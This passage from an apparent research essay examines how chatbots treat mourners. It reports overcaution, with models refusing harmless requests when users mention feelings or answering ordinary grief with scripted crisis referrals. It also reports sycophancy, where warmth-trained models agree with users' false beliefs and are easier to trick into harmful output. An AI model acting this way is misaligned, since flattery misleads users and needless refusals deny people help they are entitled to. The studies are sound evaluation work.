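That training could backfire with mourners. The false norms in CultureLens are claims about what people in a country generally do. If Miriam's family tells a chatbot that they don't keep the rule of silence during shiva, they are right about their own household, but a model trained to question stated norms might correct them. A tester should therefore pair false claims about a community with true statements about one family.

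A careful prompt can also improve cultural fit without training. In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) studied 625 mental-health cases in Bangla from Facebook groups, a television advice programme and student questionnaires. Some concerned miscarriage. Psychologists answered 188 cases and three models answered the rest. The prompt gave the models the role of a compassionate adviser, examples of the psychologists' replies and steps for reflecting on the person's situation.

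Another model, Grok 4, scored the replies from 1 to 5. The new prompt raised the cultural appropriateness score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three models, from 3.2 with a plain prompt to 3.9, while the psychologists averaged 4.6. Of the four criteria, every model scored lowest on cultural appropriateness.

Ethical soundness, which covers safe advice, rose by 0.7 for all three models, so manners and safety improved together. This is weak evidence that the two can't be trained separately, because the prompt asked for both and one judge gave all the scores. Grok's agreement with psychologists was also lowest in the cases where safety matters most, at 0.57 for self-destructive thoughts and 0.59 for sexual abuse, compared with 0.71 overall.

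### What warmth training costs

Training a language model to have a kinder manner can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, first circulated in 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies more warmly without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

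Models trained to be warm gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, but their errors on medical questions rose by 8.6 points. They therefore became more harmful if harm includes wrong medical advice, such as a gentle but incorrect answer to a grieving diabetic's question about insulin.

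Researchers disagree about why models trained to sound warm become less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, which suggests that warmth caused the errors. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the experiment on a larger scale and added a version trained on ChatGPT's original replies, with the tone unchanged. It lost about as much accuracy as the warm version, and sometimes more. On a test of general knowledge, for example, DeepSeek's score fell by 14 points after neutral training and by 5 after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between the chatty training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

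Both studies could be partly right. Shi and colleagues used only small models, and their neutral replies were originals, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared two sets of rewritten replies. On either account, a developer should not train on warm replies alone and assume that the model will stay accurate.

The finding about refusals is not settled either. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to trick into producing harmful content. They reduced the problem by training on conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the model stays warm while calming things down. If that holds more widely, the link between warmth and weaker safety comes partly from how developers choose training examples. Most friendly conversations don't call for a refusal, so a model trained on them gets little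 practice at refusing kindly.

### From comfort to agreement

The models' readiness to agree with false beliefs is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Tact is especially prone to sycophancy because both involve leaving out unwelcome things.

Suppose Ruth writes, "My brother didn't shed a tear at Mum's funeral. He never loved her, did he?" One reply is "It must have hurt to see him so calm." Another is "No, it doesn't sound as if he did." Both are sympathetic, but the second judges a man the model knows almost nothing about, who may think that restraint at a funeral is good manners. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes comforting someone from endorsing their view of other people, and points out that tone alone doesn't show which a reply is doing.

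Ruth may well prefer the second reply, and so may a rater who imagines being her. If the developer trains the model on those choices, the training rewards agreement. Her brother isn't there to object, so nothing in the conversation corrects the model. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, describes a loop in which training on people's preferences rewards warmth and tests that give a single overall score reward it again, even when the reply has little substance. But approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about which stage of training produces it, and argues that they disagree partly because of how they measured it.

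A model doesn't usually need to flatter people to seem warm. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but beyond a certain point more validation mostly stopped making replies seem warmer. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where the most flattering replies again seemed warmer. Ruth's message is about such a conflict, so raters who reward warmth might push a model towards the wrong answer.

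*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associated the excited manner of sycophancy with good qualities, but not its obsequiousness. It also found a link between sycophancy and empathy, so a tester who asks only whether a reply is empathetic could reward flattery. It would be better to write items like Ruth's, in which the mourner invites the model to agree with something unfair or false, and to have raters score comfort and agreement separately. "It must have hurt to see him so calm" should score well on comfort without agreeing with the mourner's claim.

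### Crisis lines for ordinary grief

Safety training might also make replies to mourners less tactful. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. But a widow who writes "I don't know how to live without him" may only be describing grief. If the model replies with little more than a phone number, she may find the reply impersonal.

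Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to people in ordinary grief. There is better evidence that emotional wording makes models overcautious in general. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a sentence about the user's feelings before harmless requests taken from safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 17% to 21%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 6% to 23%. Sometimes a model sympathised with the user but never answered the question, which would have been useless to Anna, who needed to know what to do that week.

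When Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. Both studies used small models, and neither was about bereavement.

The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16, including both users and professionals, about chatbots that decline to discuss mental health. One user began having very personal conversations with ChatGPT after a parent died in an accident. She recalled feeling shame when a chatbot first refused a subject, though she didn't say that the subject was her grief. Another user felt "infantilized" when he mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older and was told to see a doctor. Professionals mostly defended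 such referrals, and one user who had been angry at the time later decided that ChatGPT had been right. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects similar complaints about scripted crisis messages and argues that an abrupt refusal can itself do psychological harm, but it doesn't count cases.

The audit of mental health advice by Flathers and colleagues contains a milder example. In one reply to a case of ordinary bereavement, GPT-5 mini told the mourner to seek professional help if they were using alcohol or drugs to cope or had thoughts of harming themselves. The same sentence might appear in a doctor's leaflet on grief, but it would be more jarring as a reply to someone who had only written that the house was quiet.

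Removing crisis messages altogether would be dangerous. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the users' messages. Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that clinicians wanted, such as directing the person to a particular source of help, in 35.3% of conversations. Models can therefore offer too little help to people in danger, though they may also offer too much to people who are only sad.

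A tester could catch both errors by scoring a pair of test items together, like the two scenes at Miriam's house. In the first item, the widow writes, "I don't know how to live without him." In the second, she adds, "and I don't intend to." The second message calls for urgent help. A good reply to the first would respond to her loss and perhaps gently ask what she means.

### Whose manners the model learns

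Even a model that passes all these tests may have learned only what its raters like. Averaging their choices can also exaggerate the majority's taste. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a bright condolence and 20% prefer a sombre one. In the usual method, the developer gives each reply a score such that the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, here ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The developer then trains the model to raise its score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. At the best compromise, the odds that it writes the bright letter are multiplied by

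4^(1/β)

If the model started with no preference between the two letters and β is 1, it writes the bright letter 80% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. If β is 0.1 instead, the odds in favour of the bright letter are about a million to one, so the model almost never writes the sombre letter, even though a fifth of raters preferred it.

A model that learns the raters' taste still learns decorum if the raters belong to the same group as the mourners and answer according to what that group expects, but raters often won't meet both conditions. A rater who finds formal letters dull may choose a chatty condolence letter, although she would be offended if her father's employer sent it to her after his death. Raters from elsewhere may correctly choose what their own neighbours expect and still be wrong about what the mourner's neighbours expect.

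The results from CultureLens suggest that models start from one set of manners. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than the norms of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. These results can't show whether the default comes from the raters or the original training text, but a mourner who doesn't say where she lives gets it either way.

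Developers may do better to train models to apply norms and leave the norms themselves open to change. In NORMCRAFT, a burial society could correct the list of norms before the answering model reads it. The fine-tuned models in CultureLens resisted false norms even about countries missing from their training, so they must have learned something more general than a list of customs.

An experiment with condolence letters could show whether a developer has taught a model its raters' manners or how to fit the occasion. One copy of the model would be trained on ratings from people in Chengdu and another on ratings from people in Chicago. Both copies would then write to mourners in both cities, with each prompt stating where the mourner lives, and local people would mark the letters without knowing which copy wrote them. The copies would have learned their raters' manners if each did well only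 in its own raters' city, and to fit the occasion if both did well in both cities.
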